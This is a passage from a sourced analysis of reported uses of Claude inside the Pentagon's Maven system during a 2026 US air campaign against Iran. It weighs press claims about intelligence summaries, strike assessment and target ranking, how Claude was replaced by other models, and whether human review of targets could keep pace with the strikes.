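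The Post's sources say commanders had come to depend on the system. Klare also gives Claude a larger role, writing that after Maven's merger with Claude, commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The combined system could then review damage reports after an attack and produce new lists within minutes. Klare names no source for this, and like the Post, he credits the combined system, not Claude alone. The officials he quotes elsewhere in the article were talking about Maven or AI tools in general.

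The historical argument is right about how Maven is built. The Georgetown study and the Marine Corps' decision to use Maven without Claude both support it. The Pentagon's leaders evidently also thought Maven and Claude were separable. On 9 March, four days after the department was told to remove Anthropic's products, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

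But people can come to depend on a component that the software could run without. If CENTCOM's staff had come to rely on Claude to read incoming reports, they could not have gone back to reading everything themselves without slowing down or adding people. Defense One's argument does not address this kind of dependence.

Joshi's description also leaves more room for influence than the word "interface" suggests. A program that decides which tool to run and which findings go into the summary affects what an officer sees, even if it never proposes a target. The size of that effect depends on how often officers check the records behind the summary, which nobody outside the military seems to know.

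The two accounts mostly cover different things. Defense One describes the software's design, while the Post's sources describe a headquarters at war. They conflict on a narrower point, which is whether Claude itself proposed and ranked targets. The Post's wording allows that reading, but Joshi's does not.

### How hard Claude was to replace

Pentagon officials said at the time that they could not drop Claude quickly, which suggests it was more than a convenience. On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month to begin moving away from Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The article describes the products as "currently being used in US military operations in Iran". If that reflects what Stanley said, it would be the closest thing to an official confirmation of Claude's part in the war,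 but the sentence is a paraphrase and the description may be Bloomberg's own.

Part of the delay in replacing Claude came from how the Pentagon buys and installs software, and had little to do with how good Claude was. Emil Michael said in the spring that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a model to classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. One researcher told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

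Other reasons do concern Claude. Before the war, a senior official told Axios that rival companies "are just behind" in specialized government applications. Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty* cites two Reuters sources who said Maven uses multiple prompts and workflows, and it presents these as a reason the ban affected Palantir directly. The prompts are standing instructions to the model. One that works well with Claude may work badly with another model, so engineers replacing Claude have to retest each prompt and rewrite some.

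Users also have to adjust when one model replaces another. Each model makes different mistakes, and people who have spent months with Claude learn which answers to double-check. The researcher who spoke to Scientific American studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and worried that the risk would rise slightly during a changeover. Staff might keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones.

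The replacement nevertheless moved fairly quickly. In June Michael said the department was about two-thirds finished, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 10 September he told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. MeriTalk gives the deadline as 29 September, four weeks after the date implied by the March instruction.

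These statements give a rough timetable for Maven's changeover. If Stanley was right, it began no earlier than mid-April, and if "months ago" means at least two, it was over by about mid-July. It therefore took about three months at most, which is quick for the Pentagon and suggests that Maven could function without Claude.

Michael's remarks in September also settled whether Anthropic's model had been in Maven, which WIRED had been unable to verify in March. He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "have liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. They could hardly have made the comparison unless Anthropic's model had been in Maven. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Bloomberg's sources had spoken of several language models on Maven in early March,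 but Michael's account agrees with CSIS, which said Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions up to then. So if officers used a language model in Maven during the first strikes on Iran, it was very probably Claude, though this doesn't establish what they used it for.

Sankar said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. According to Stan, Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (which anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build applications on the platform choose among them.

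Michael and Sankar both have reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar's company advertises software that works with any model. They are probably reliable when they say Claude is no longer in Maven, because many Maven users could see for themselves if that were false. Their claims that the change did no harm deserve less trust. One official told Vincent that a task that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, and the gap partly reflects limits on what users may connect to that platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about Maven. But it suggests that opinion inside the department is less uniform than Michael described.

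Claude's replacement in Maven is also a poor test of how much CENTCOM needed it in March. The heaviest bombing ended with the April ceasefire, and the changeover can hardly have started before then. It therefore doesn't show how American forces would have managed without Claude in the first week, when they were hitting hundreds of targets a day. The Pentagon could have tried to remove Claude immediately but chose to keep it through the fighting, which suggests that officers valued it at the time.

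The Pentagon replaced Claude with several competitors, so Maven did not go back to working without a language model. The replacement shows that other models can do Claude's job to the military's satisfaction, but it is almost no evidence of whether Maven's users could now manage without one.

Sankar said in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he doesn't regret it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*. This is consistent with his statement about the Pentagon, since Palantir also sells AIP to commercial customers, who can choose their own models.

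## Intelligence assessments

The Wall Street Journal lists "intelligence assessments" first among CENTCOM's uses of Claude. An intelligence assessment is a judgment on a question that the available reports do not settle, such as whether an Iranian missile unit is preparing to fire. An analyst compares many reports, some of them wrong or contradictory, and writes a conclusion, naming its sources and stating how far to trust it.

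American intelligence agencies have written rules for intelligence assessments. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded them in 2004 because of the 9/11 attacks and the failed estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. *Analytic Standards* requires analysts to describe the quality and age of their sources, including possible enemy deception, to separate facts from their own assumptions, and to consider other explanations.

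The directive gives words of likelihood fixed meanings, such as a 55 to 80 percent chance for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely." An analyst's confidence is separate and depends on the strength of the evidence behind the estimate. An analyst with excellent sources may still conclude that the chance is about even. The university adds that agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

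Assessment is distinct from collection, which gathers images, intercepted calls and other raw material, and from targeting, in which officers decide what to attack and with which weapon. But in a bombing campaign, an assessment can come close to a targeting decision. An analyst who judges that missile launchers are probably at a certain warehouse has already made much of the case for attacking it.

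### What the sources said about Claude

The Wall Street Journal gave no details beyond the phrase "intelligence assessments". The Washington Post wrote that "the system" had provided "summaries of intelligence coming in from the field", but this describes its general use, not its use in Iran specifically. A source told WIRED that Claude helps sift large volumes of intelligence, and sources told The Independent and CBS much the same. The closest on-the-record statement is Emil Michael's remark to CBS News that the Pentagon uses Claude to synthesize documents.

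These accounts are more consistent than those of any other task, and they describe work that language models are clearly built to do. But most of them describe summarizing, which is less than assessing. If two reports disagree about where a missile battery is, a good summary gives both locations, but an assessment requires judging which report is more believable and why. Only the Journal's sources connected Claude with "assessments", and since the wording is the newspaper's paraphrase, they may have meant only that Claude helped with reading the material.

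Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force made a more ambitious claim in *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published by the Washington Institute on 2 November. She wrote that Claude "provided an additional reasoning layer within Maven". Brennan is a serving officer, which gives the phrase some authority, but she relies on published sources in this part of the article and does not claim to have seen Claude in use. "Reasoning" could mean weighing evidence or just working out which records answer a question.

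Claude may not even have done all the summarizing. Maven already had language software that could pick names, places and other items out of text, according to benvanroo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill*. Benvanroo, who took part in Project Maven and now runs an AI company, says he has no information about the Iran strikes beyond what others have reported. The older software could pick out every place name in a thousand reports, but explaining in a paragraph what the reports say about one of those places is much more likely to need a model like Claude.

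### The Spider's Web demonstration

An Anthropic demonstration gives some idea of what Claude's intelligence assessments might look like. In June 2025, Kunaal Sharma of Anthropic showed how Claude could produce an analytical report on Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June. He used only public information.

The demonstration shows that Claude could gather scattered accounts of a recent military event and write them up in the style of an analyst's report. It is much weaker evidence of how well Claude would assess secret intelligence during a war. Journalists and research groups had already done much of the analysis of the public material on Spider's Web before Claude read it. An analyst at CENTCOM may have to work from a blurred image and part of a phone call, with no article to explain them.

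Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft in Spider's Web, about twice as many as American officials estimated. A report that gave only one of these figures would look complete but mislead its reader. To choose between them, an analyst would need satellite images of the bases and a judgment about how much reason Ukraine had to exaggerate.

### Strike assessment

Strike assessment, which the US military calls battle damage assessment, means judging what a weapon hit and how badly. Commanders use it to decide whether to attack again.

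One of the Washington Post's sources said that "the AI tools also evaluate a strike after it is initiated". The source did not say which tools, and "after it is initiated" could mean monitoring a strike still under way, before there is any damage to judge.

If a missile hits a radar station, computer vision can compare satellite images from before and after the strike and mark a collapsed roof. The images may not show whether the radar still works, so analysts also look for its signals and read reports from pilots or intercepted conversations. Claude could summarize that written material. Commercial versions of Claude accept images, so it could in principle examine the photographs too, but none of the sources describes CENTCOM using it this way.

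The image software is more likely than the language model to do the visual work, since Maven could assess damage before it had a language model, as Defense One noted. If Klare is right that the combined system reviews damage reports, the language model is probably used later, after a person or another system has judged the damage and written it down. The Post's source may have meant either stage.

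### How a summary can go wrong

The following example is invented. An officer asks a language model what is known about a warehouse near an Iranian port, and the model receives three reports:

- Four days ago, an image analyst wrote that two trucks at the warehouse "may be" missile launchers.
- Yesterday, an intercepted caller said that "the equipment" would move tonight, without saying from where.
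- This morning, an informant of unknown reliability said that displaced families were sleeping in part of the building.

The model answers, "Two missile launchers are at the warehouse and will move tonight."

The sentence is clear but contains four errors. The model changed "may be" to "are", which removes the analyst's uncertainty. It invented a link between the phone call and the warehouse. It presents a four-day-old observation as current. It also omits the families, which is the most serious error because nothing in the answer would lead the officer to ask about them.

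Researchers have measured how often language models omit or invent information in summaries, though not for Claude reading military intelligence. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) examined 80 machine-written summaries of software bug reports and found missing information in about 48 percent and fabricated content in about 12 percent. The rates could easily be higher or lower for intelligence reports. Omissions were four times as common as fabrications, which probably matters more than the exact rates because most public worry about language models concerns fabrications.

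Language models can make uncertain statements sound more certain when they rewrite them, and one study found this in a Claude model. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models either rephrased the sentences without changing their meaning or rewrote them for newspaper readers and patients. Another model then compared how certain each version sounded. The rewrites changed the expressed certainty in up to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The model listed as Claude 4.5 (H), presumably the small Haiku version, made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five.

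Repeated rewriting is the most worrying part for intelligence work, where a field report may go into a daily summary, then a briefing, then a commander's notes. If a model rewrites the text at each stage, it could drop "possibly" at any of them. Under ODNI's scale, even changing "likely" to "very likely" raises the stated probability from 55–80 percent to at least 80 percent.

These rates may not apply directly to CENTCOM. The researchers deliberately used simple instructions, and more careful ones reduced the distortion without removing it. Human readers agreed only weakly about which sentences sounded more certain, so the measure is rough. People also inflate claims, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human writers strengthen about 30 percent of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. Still, models' tendency to inflate claims does not seem to be an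 accident of one experiment. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews other studies of how models express uncertainty, including one that found they tend to favor sounding helpful and decisive over hedging.

A model can also write a convincing report from poor material. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 machine-written situation reports on five natural disasters with 121 from professional humanitarian organizations. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports using only social media posts. For one disaster, Cyclone Idai, the best group of machine reports scored 0.827 for covering the expected topics, and the professional reports scored 0.821. But across three of the disasters, the machine reports reproduced only 5 to 11 percent of the figures that officials published the same day.

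Most of those figures were never in the posts, so it would be unfair to fault the models for leaving them out. CENTCOM has far better sources than social media, but a summary in Maven can omit important facts for the same reason if AIP's search misses the records that contain them. The machine reports in Kumar's study were also consistently worse at stating when a report was issued and by whom. An analyst needs those details to notice that information is out of date, as it reportedly was for the school in Minab.

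### Would analysts catch the errors?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks language models are too unreliable for any part of targeting, including support for human decisions. She writes that they fabricate, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She does not say which tasks the figure covers, so it is not much use, because the same model may copy a date correctly nearly every time but do badly at guessing who carried out an attack. She also argues that models are unlikely to cope with the novel situations of war. This objection seems weaker for summarizing than for planning, because a model can repeat what a report says about a new event if it is given the report.

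Khlaaf's better argument starts from Anthropic's own position that models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. She argues that they must then also be too unreliable to advise people about targets, because the only difference between the two uses is a person who is prone to automation bias. This does not quite follow, since a model that is wrong one time in twenty is far less dangerous if somebody catches most of its mistakes. But Anthropic's distinction does depend on how well people check the model's output.

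Mary (Missy) Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who once advised Palantir, makes a similar point in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), which calls for a ban on using generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until researchers can model and predict its fabrications. It is unclear whether an intelligence summary "guides" a weapon. Three days after the bombing began, she told the Associated Press, "You're going to kill noncombatants," but accepted that the military could use such models in planning strikes if people "verify, verify, verify" (*Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer).

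The military's defenders reply that analysts do check. They can add that far more material arrives than people can read, so without an imperfect summary it would often go unread. This is a good argument for using Claude to decide which reports a person should read first. If Claude points an analyst to the right three documents out of a thousand, a somewhat clumsy summary of them does little harm.

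The argument is weaker when the summary takes the place of the reports. In the invented example, an officer who opened the image analyst's report would see "may be" and the date, and the call transcript would show that the caller never mentioned the warehouse. But checking each statement in the answer against its source would not reveal the families, because the answer doesn't mention them. To find an omission, someone has to read what the model left out, which takes the time the model was supposed to save.

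*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. The Washington Institute cites a general's claim that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Nobody can check a message in that time. Skipping the check may be sensible for a missile warning, since a false alarm usually does a crew much less harm than a late warning. The same speed would be much harder to defend for the intelligence behind a strike.

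It is not known whether all this made CENTCOM's judgments better or worse. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on similar AI tools used in investigations, found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence improves people's decisions.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI can speed up such errors. A strike assessment could reveal such a mistake, but only if it covers more than whether the weapon destroyed the building. If the original intelligence wrongly identified the building as a missile store, an assessment based on the same record will count its destruction as a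 success.

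## Flagging and ranking targets

Helping to choose what to bomb is the most serious task anyone has attributed to Claude in the Iran campaign. The Wall Street Journal's sources called it "target identification" and gave no details. The Washington Post, citing two sources, reported that during planning for a possible strike, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise location coordinates" and ranked them by importance.

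Even if those hundreds of suggested targets numbered close to 1,000 and US forces struck every one, they would make up less than 8 percent of the 13,000 targets the military hit in the first 38 days. The two sources were describing the planning, and Maven may have suggested many more targets once the war began. Their account does not support the common impression that Claude chose the targets for the whole campaign.

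### Suggesting, locating and ranking

The Post's sentence covers three jobs, and each suits a different kind of software.

The coordinates are the easiest detail to attribute, and very probably came from Maven's databases, whichever program displayed them. Satellite images and drone video include data about where the camera was pointing, which Maven's other software can use to work out an object's position. Shashank Joshi's Economist article *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* states that the military does not use Claude for geospatial tasks such as identifying objects. Claude could copy coordinates from a record into an answer, but this would be risky because a language model produces digits the same way it produces words. One wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the point by at least 100 meters.

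The source of the proposed targets is less clear. A candidate can come from a computer-vision detection, an old entry in a target database or a written report. Claude could help most with written reports, for example by searching a thousand of them and listing every building described as a missile store. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists "target management", computer-vision detections and generative AI as separate capabilities of Maven. This suggests that Maven can keep a target list without a language model, though a list of features doesn't show how officers combine them.

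Ranking depends on what the commander wants to achieve. In ChinaTalk's *No save point*, a podcast recorded two weeks into the war, guest Justin Mc explained that the military distinguishes high-value targets from high-payoff ones. A general's headquarters is valuable to the enemy, but destroying a fuel depot that missile launchers depend on may achieve more if the aim is to stop launches this week. He thought Maven could not make this distinction and that commanders had to.

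The Post's wording fits three ways the targets could have been ranked. An officer could have told Claude to put anything that can fire on American bases at the top of the list. Claude would then have been sorting by the officer's priorities, a nearly clerical task. If the officer asked only for the most important targets, Claude would have had to interpret "important," and the officer would have handed over much more of the judgment. Or Maven could have sorted the list by a score already in the database, with Claude doing no ranking at all.

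### From the commander's request to the orders

Joshi's article describes how CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, turns a commander's aims into air strikes. A commander first asks for options for a particular scenario, such as bombing nuclear sites or toppling the regime. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It includes no-strike lists of places such as schools and hospitals.

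A specialist called a weaponeer then matches each target with a weapon, such as a bunker-buster for a buried site. Software has long helped with this. It simulates the spread of blast, heat and fragments to estimate the chance of destroying the target and the likely harm to civilians. Officers can lay the result over a map as a jagged shape they call a "splat".

Lawyers review the targets but have no veto. A former American commander told Joshi that a lawyer says, "You can do that, but here are the consequences," and that the commander is "the ultimate lawyer". The strategy and plans directorate assembles the approved material into a war plan, which the operations directorate breaks down into air tasking orders, typically for two days ahead.

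Officers did all of this before Maven, with more people and older programs. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a longer version of the Defense One analysis, describes Maven as compressing at least some of these stages, but calls its own description of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative".

A language model could help at every stage, because every stage involves text. Some accounts describe AI being used for much more than listing targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* describes Claude as recommending both what to hit and which weapon to use. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is "reportedly" using AI even to evaluate whether an attack is legal. Both claims go further than the Post's or the Journal's sources did, and the Brennan Center's claim is about AI in general, not Claude specifically.

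| Step | What a language model could do | What reports on Iran say |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's request | Turn a broad aim into questions for the staff | Nothing specific |
| Target database | Find sites in written reports and summarize what they say | Maven with Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets (The Washington Post) |
| No-strike list | Search recent reports for signs that civilians now use a site | Nothing specific |
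| Weapon matching | Send the question to Maven's ranking tool and explain the answer | Claude recommends the weapon (GZERO Media) |
| Legal advice | Find the relevant rules and draft a memo | AI, not specifically Claude, evaluates legality (Brennan Center) |
| War plan | Draft and compare alternative plans | CENTCOM uses Claude to simulate battle scenarios (The Wall Street Journal) |
| Air tasking orders | Draft the text and look for inconsistencies | Nothing specific |

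The claim about weapons is the least convincing entry in the table because Maven's separate ranking algorithm probably does that work. The gap beside the no-strike list is unfortunate, because finding reasons not to attack a place would be one of the better uses of a program that reads quickly.

The sequence also describes deliberate targeting, in which the staff vets a target well before the attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the fighting, such as a missile launcher on a road. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed Project Maven, described this faster process in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion. A person or a system discovers the target, the staff nominates it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves or rejects it, all of which can take less than ten minutes. Shanahan said AI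 may help with discovery, but a human should review and approve what it finds.

### Whether Claude itself recommended targets

Joshi thinks Claude's role has been exaggerated. He said on the podcast that it was "not actually doing all that much" and that public accounts of it identifying targets were "misleading". Conversations with people involved in both AI and targeting led him to think that Claude's main function was to "synchronize the other models" in Maven. Defense One's description of Claude as an add-on is based partly on his account.

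Like the Post, Joshi relies on anonymous sources, and he does not say how many there were or whether any worked at CENTCOM. But he asked specifically what Claude did within Maven, while the Post described the two as one tool. In a later story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 11 March, the Post more cautiously described the American version of Maven as "powered in part" by Claude.

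However, "synchronize" is vague. An engineer could use it for an exchange that an officer would call recommending targets. Joshi's description is better if Claude only passed on a finished ranking, but the Post's is better if Claude chose which records to use or decided the order itself.

In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) gave a third description, that Maven "uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate so-called points of interest". CENTCOM's spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, had used the phrase "points of interest" in March about AI tools he refused to name. Bloomberg cited no source for its sentence, so it does not amount to CENTCOM confirming Claude's part.

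A point of interest also doesn't yet amount to a target. It could be a truck that an analyst should check again and may decide is a farm truck. In Shanahan's terms, generating points of interest is part of discovery, whereas the Post's account of a ranked list with coordinates sounds closer to nomination. The military has an obvious reason to prefer the milder "points of interest", but the phrase may be accurate, since officers could have treated the hundreds of suggestions as leads and built proper target files for only some of them.

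Maven's other software probably found and located most of the suggested targets, with Claude collecting and presenting information about them. It is unclear whether Claude also ranked them. Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, writes that Claude helps planners "decide on targets and priorities", but his article doesn't settle the question because he links to newspaper reports for the military's use of Claude and does not claim any inside knowledge.

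Nobody will be able to say which of the suggestions came from Claude if the Pentagon kept no better records in Iran than it did for its strikes in February 2024. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, describe an American airstrike that month that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but the military has since said that it cannot tell which individual strikes involved AI.

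### How long people could have spent on each target

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment puts the interval at about 70 seconds, which would mean more than 1,200 targets in a day. Over the first 38 days, US forces hit 13,000 targets, or one every four minutes and a little more. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes Maven as optimized for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which is 24 times the rate at which US forces hit targets on the first day.

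All of these figures are the time between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. A factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes much longer to build, because many people work on different cars at once.

CENTCOM's staff had also started earlier. The Post's sources described suggestions made before the war, and staff would normally have been preparing the first day's air tasking orders for two days. Joshi reports that Israeli planners astonished their American counterparts by arriving with a list of thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions needed for each. Shanahan assumes that one first-day target, the school in Minab, was already in the "standing target deck" as a military facility. The military had probably settled on a large share of the first 1,000 targets in advance, but nobody has published the figure.

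If each target needed 30 minutes of a person's attention, a thousand targets would need 500 person-hours. The 30 minutes is a guess that allows time to open the main records and look at a recent image. CENTCOM could have done all the checks on the first day with 42 people each working a 12-hour shift, or over the week before with nine people working eight hours a day. Even at two hours per target, 36 people could have finished in that week. These are small numbers for a headquarters planning a major war, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that people had no time to check.

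At 340 targets a day, the average for the first 38 days, the same 30-minute review of each target would have taken 170 person-hours a day, or about 14 people on 12-hour shifts. CENTCOM could have supplied them, but extra staff do not help much when a launcher will drive away in ten minutes. Shanahan said that in every American conflict, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the deliberate list. The share of hurried reviews may therefore have risen as the campaign went on, even though the daily number of strikes fell.

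The approving commander's time is also much harder to divide than the staff's. One officer who gave each of 1,000 targets a single minute would need almost 17 hours. Shanahan expects that approval conversations can be very brief, with the commander relying on the staff, except for sensitive targets that go to a four-star officer, the defense secretary or the White House. The "final decision" that officials stress may therefore be the shortest review a target gets. This is not necessarily careless, but it makes the approval about as reliable as the staff's checking.

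The calculation doesn't show whether anyone spent 30 minutes on a target, or what they did with the time. Ten reviewers who read the same outdated record will all approve the target. The count also leaves out the suggestions officers rejected, which took time to review as well.

Choosing targets early gives people more time to review each one, but the information can go out of date. An Israeli analyst told Joshi that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left the building and families had moved in. The Israeli military rechecked its targets periodically, but not often enough. Rechecking several thousand targets is a large and tedious job that a language model might do well if someone gives it recent reports.

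### Human approval and the limit on autonomous weapons

American officials have repeatedly said that people choose the targets. Hawkins told Manson that target selection follows a "rigorous, legal process" involving commanders. The Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, gives commanders final approval, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Defense One states that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets.

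That description is too broad for the rules on weapons. Directive 3000.09 governs them, and Shanahan pointed out that it does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase he said one could "parse all day long". It also requires a senior review before the Pentagon designs such a weapon and another before it fields one. These restrictions cover weapons that pick their own targets, but not a missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved. So the human approval that officials describe in Iran appears to come mainly from how commanders run targeting, and the directive alone would not stop the Pentagon from building weapons that strike without that approval.

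Anthropic's limit covers only weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement. If officers approved each target on Maven's list, the reported use falls outside the limit, even if Claude wrote the entire list. Joshi reports that people in both the American and Israeli forces approve each target, except in extreme circumstances such as air defense against many incoming projectiles. That exception has little to do with a list of buildings to bomb.

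An officer who approves everything is a harder case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Manson and Chang that targeting could become so fast that human decisions are little more than a "rubber stamp". Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality". Read literally, Anthropic's limit still allows this, because a person has taken part. But approving targets without thought defeats the limit's purpose, because Anthropic adopted it on the grounds that current models are too unreliable to act unchecked.

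The share of suggestions that officers rejected would help show which side of this line CENTCOM was on. Rejecting 50 out of 500 would suggest that they were checking the list, while rejecting none could mean either that the list was excellent or that the review was nominal. Planting a few known errors in the list would distinguish between those two explanations, as when airports test security screeners with images of fake weapons. No public report gives a rejection rate for Iran or mentions such a test. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight in the campaign "remains unclear".

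The limit might matter more in a later war. Some insiders told Joshi that the growing scale and tempo of strikes give militaries a reason to let computers fire on the targets they generate. He calls autonomous strikes a hypothetical concern for now.

### What speed does to judgment

Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, sees the Iran campaign as the latest step in a long effort to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He and Helen Kinsella write that in the Second World War it could take weeks or months to turn aerial photographs into a finished target file. In 1991 Iraq's mobile launchers could fire a missile and be miles away before American forces located them, which gave the United States a strong reason to find and attack targets faster. Armed drones later put the camera and the missile on the same aircraft.

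This history suggests that AI did not create the desire for speed. Jones and Kinsella worry that people become increasingly passive as the machine speeds up. They quote the Pentagon's AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be right when a missile is about to hit a base, but it is much less persuasive when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

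Jones told Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, that it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the first strikes in that way without AI. Earlier wars give some reason to doubt this. According to Joshi's article, the United States flew around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. It had much larger forces then, and a sortie is not the same as a target, but a very heavy first day was possible without a language model. AI probably did more to reduce the number of planners needed. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, cites a classified study in which staff using Palantir's system planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower.

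Jones also argues that AI multiplies "the degrees of error" by orders of magnitude. The number of mistakes can grow even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 100 is wrong, 1,000 strikes produce ten mistakes and 13,000 produce 130. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, which at a constant error rate means ten times as many mistakes a day. Joshi writes that modern American and Israeli systems are far better than older ones at limiting civilian casualties per strike. Both could be right, because fewer deaths per strike can still mean more deaths overall if the number of strikes rises enough.

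Nobody has published an error rate for Iran. Feldstein mentioned reports of about 10 percent for Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza, but said he did not know the American figure, which was either classified or had not been calculated. There is no real basis for applying the Israeli rate to the 13,000 American targets, which would give 1,300 errors, because the two militaries use different rules and partly different software.

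In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Feldstein doubts that the data going into Maven gets much vetting, since such systems exist because people cannot read it all. Militaries hope that the software will separate the useful information from the noise. He adds that during Maven's development, image-recognition models that were right 70 percent of the time in places like Afghanistan fell below 30 percent in the forests of the Philippines. Iran's terrain is mostly closer to Afghanistan's, but a model that misses or mislabels three objects in ten still needs somebody to check it. If nobody vets the data at the start, the person who reviews the target at the end may be the only check.

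Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that this person needs both the time to ask how old the information is and the inclination to doubt it. He thinks people tend to accept what the screen shows them. The arithmetic above suggests that CENTCOM could have found the time for targets it chose in advance, but it doesn't show whether anyone was inclined to doubt the information.

He also doubts that speed is worth as much as commanders suppose. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring success. Joshi made a similar criticism on the podcast, saying that the systems were built to hit so many command posts at once that the enemy cannot respond, but that two weeks into the war CENTCOM was still announcing totals of 6,000 and more as if they were a measure of progress. A ranked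 list can make this worse, because there is always another target on it. Shanahan told a Stanford workshop that AI ought to give officers more time for each decision, but that "Type A" personalities may use the time to make more decisions instead.

Lindsay emphasizes the people and organizations that use the tools. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, he classes Claude as a decision support system, which gives people information and plans, rather than as a weapon. He argues that such systems are only as good as the organizations around them. American forces made serious targeting errors long before language models existed. Vietnamese decoys often misled a computerized surveillance system in the 1960s and 1970s, an advanced American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and faulty intelligence led bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.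 He also thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement probably caused more civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did.

Lindsay argues that AI improves prediction but people still have to judge what to predict and what to do about it, so more AI makes people more important in war. The argument is convincing about what good targeting needs, but a military won't necessarily act on it. An organization can buy software that makes human judgment more valuable and then cut the staff who exercise it, and there are signs that the Pentagon did so. Shanahan suspects that CENTCOM had too few targeting experts. An official told Joshi that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by 90 percent and that CENTCOM's own team was at a third of its earlier size, with the heaviest losses among those who worked on planning and in the cells that run strikes. If Lindsay is right about organizations,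 those cuts probably weakened the checks on CENTCOM's target lists more than the choice of language model did.

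## Simulating battle scenarios

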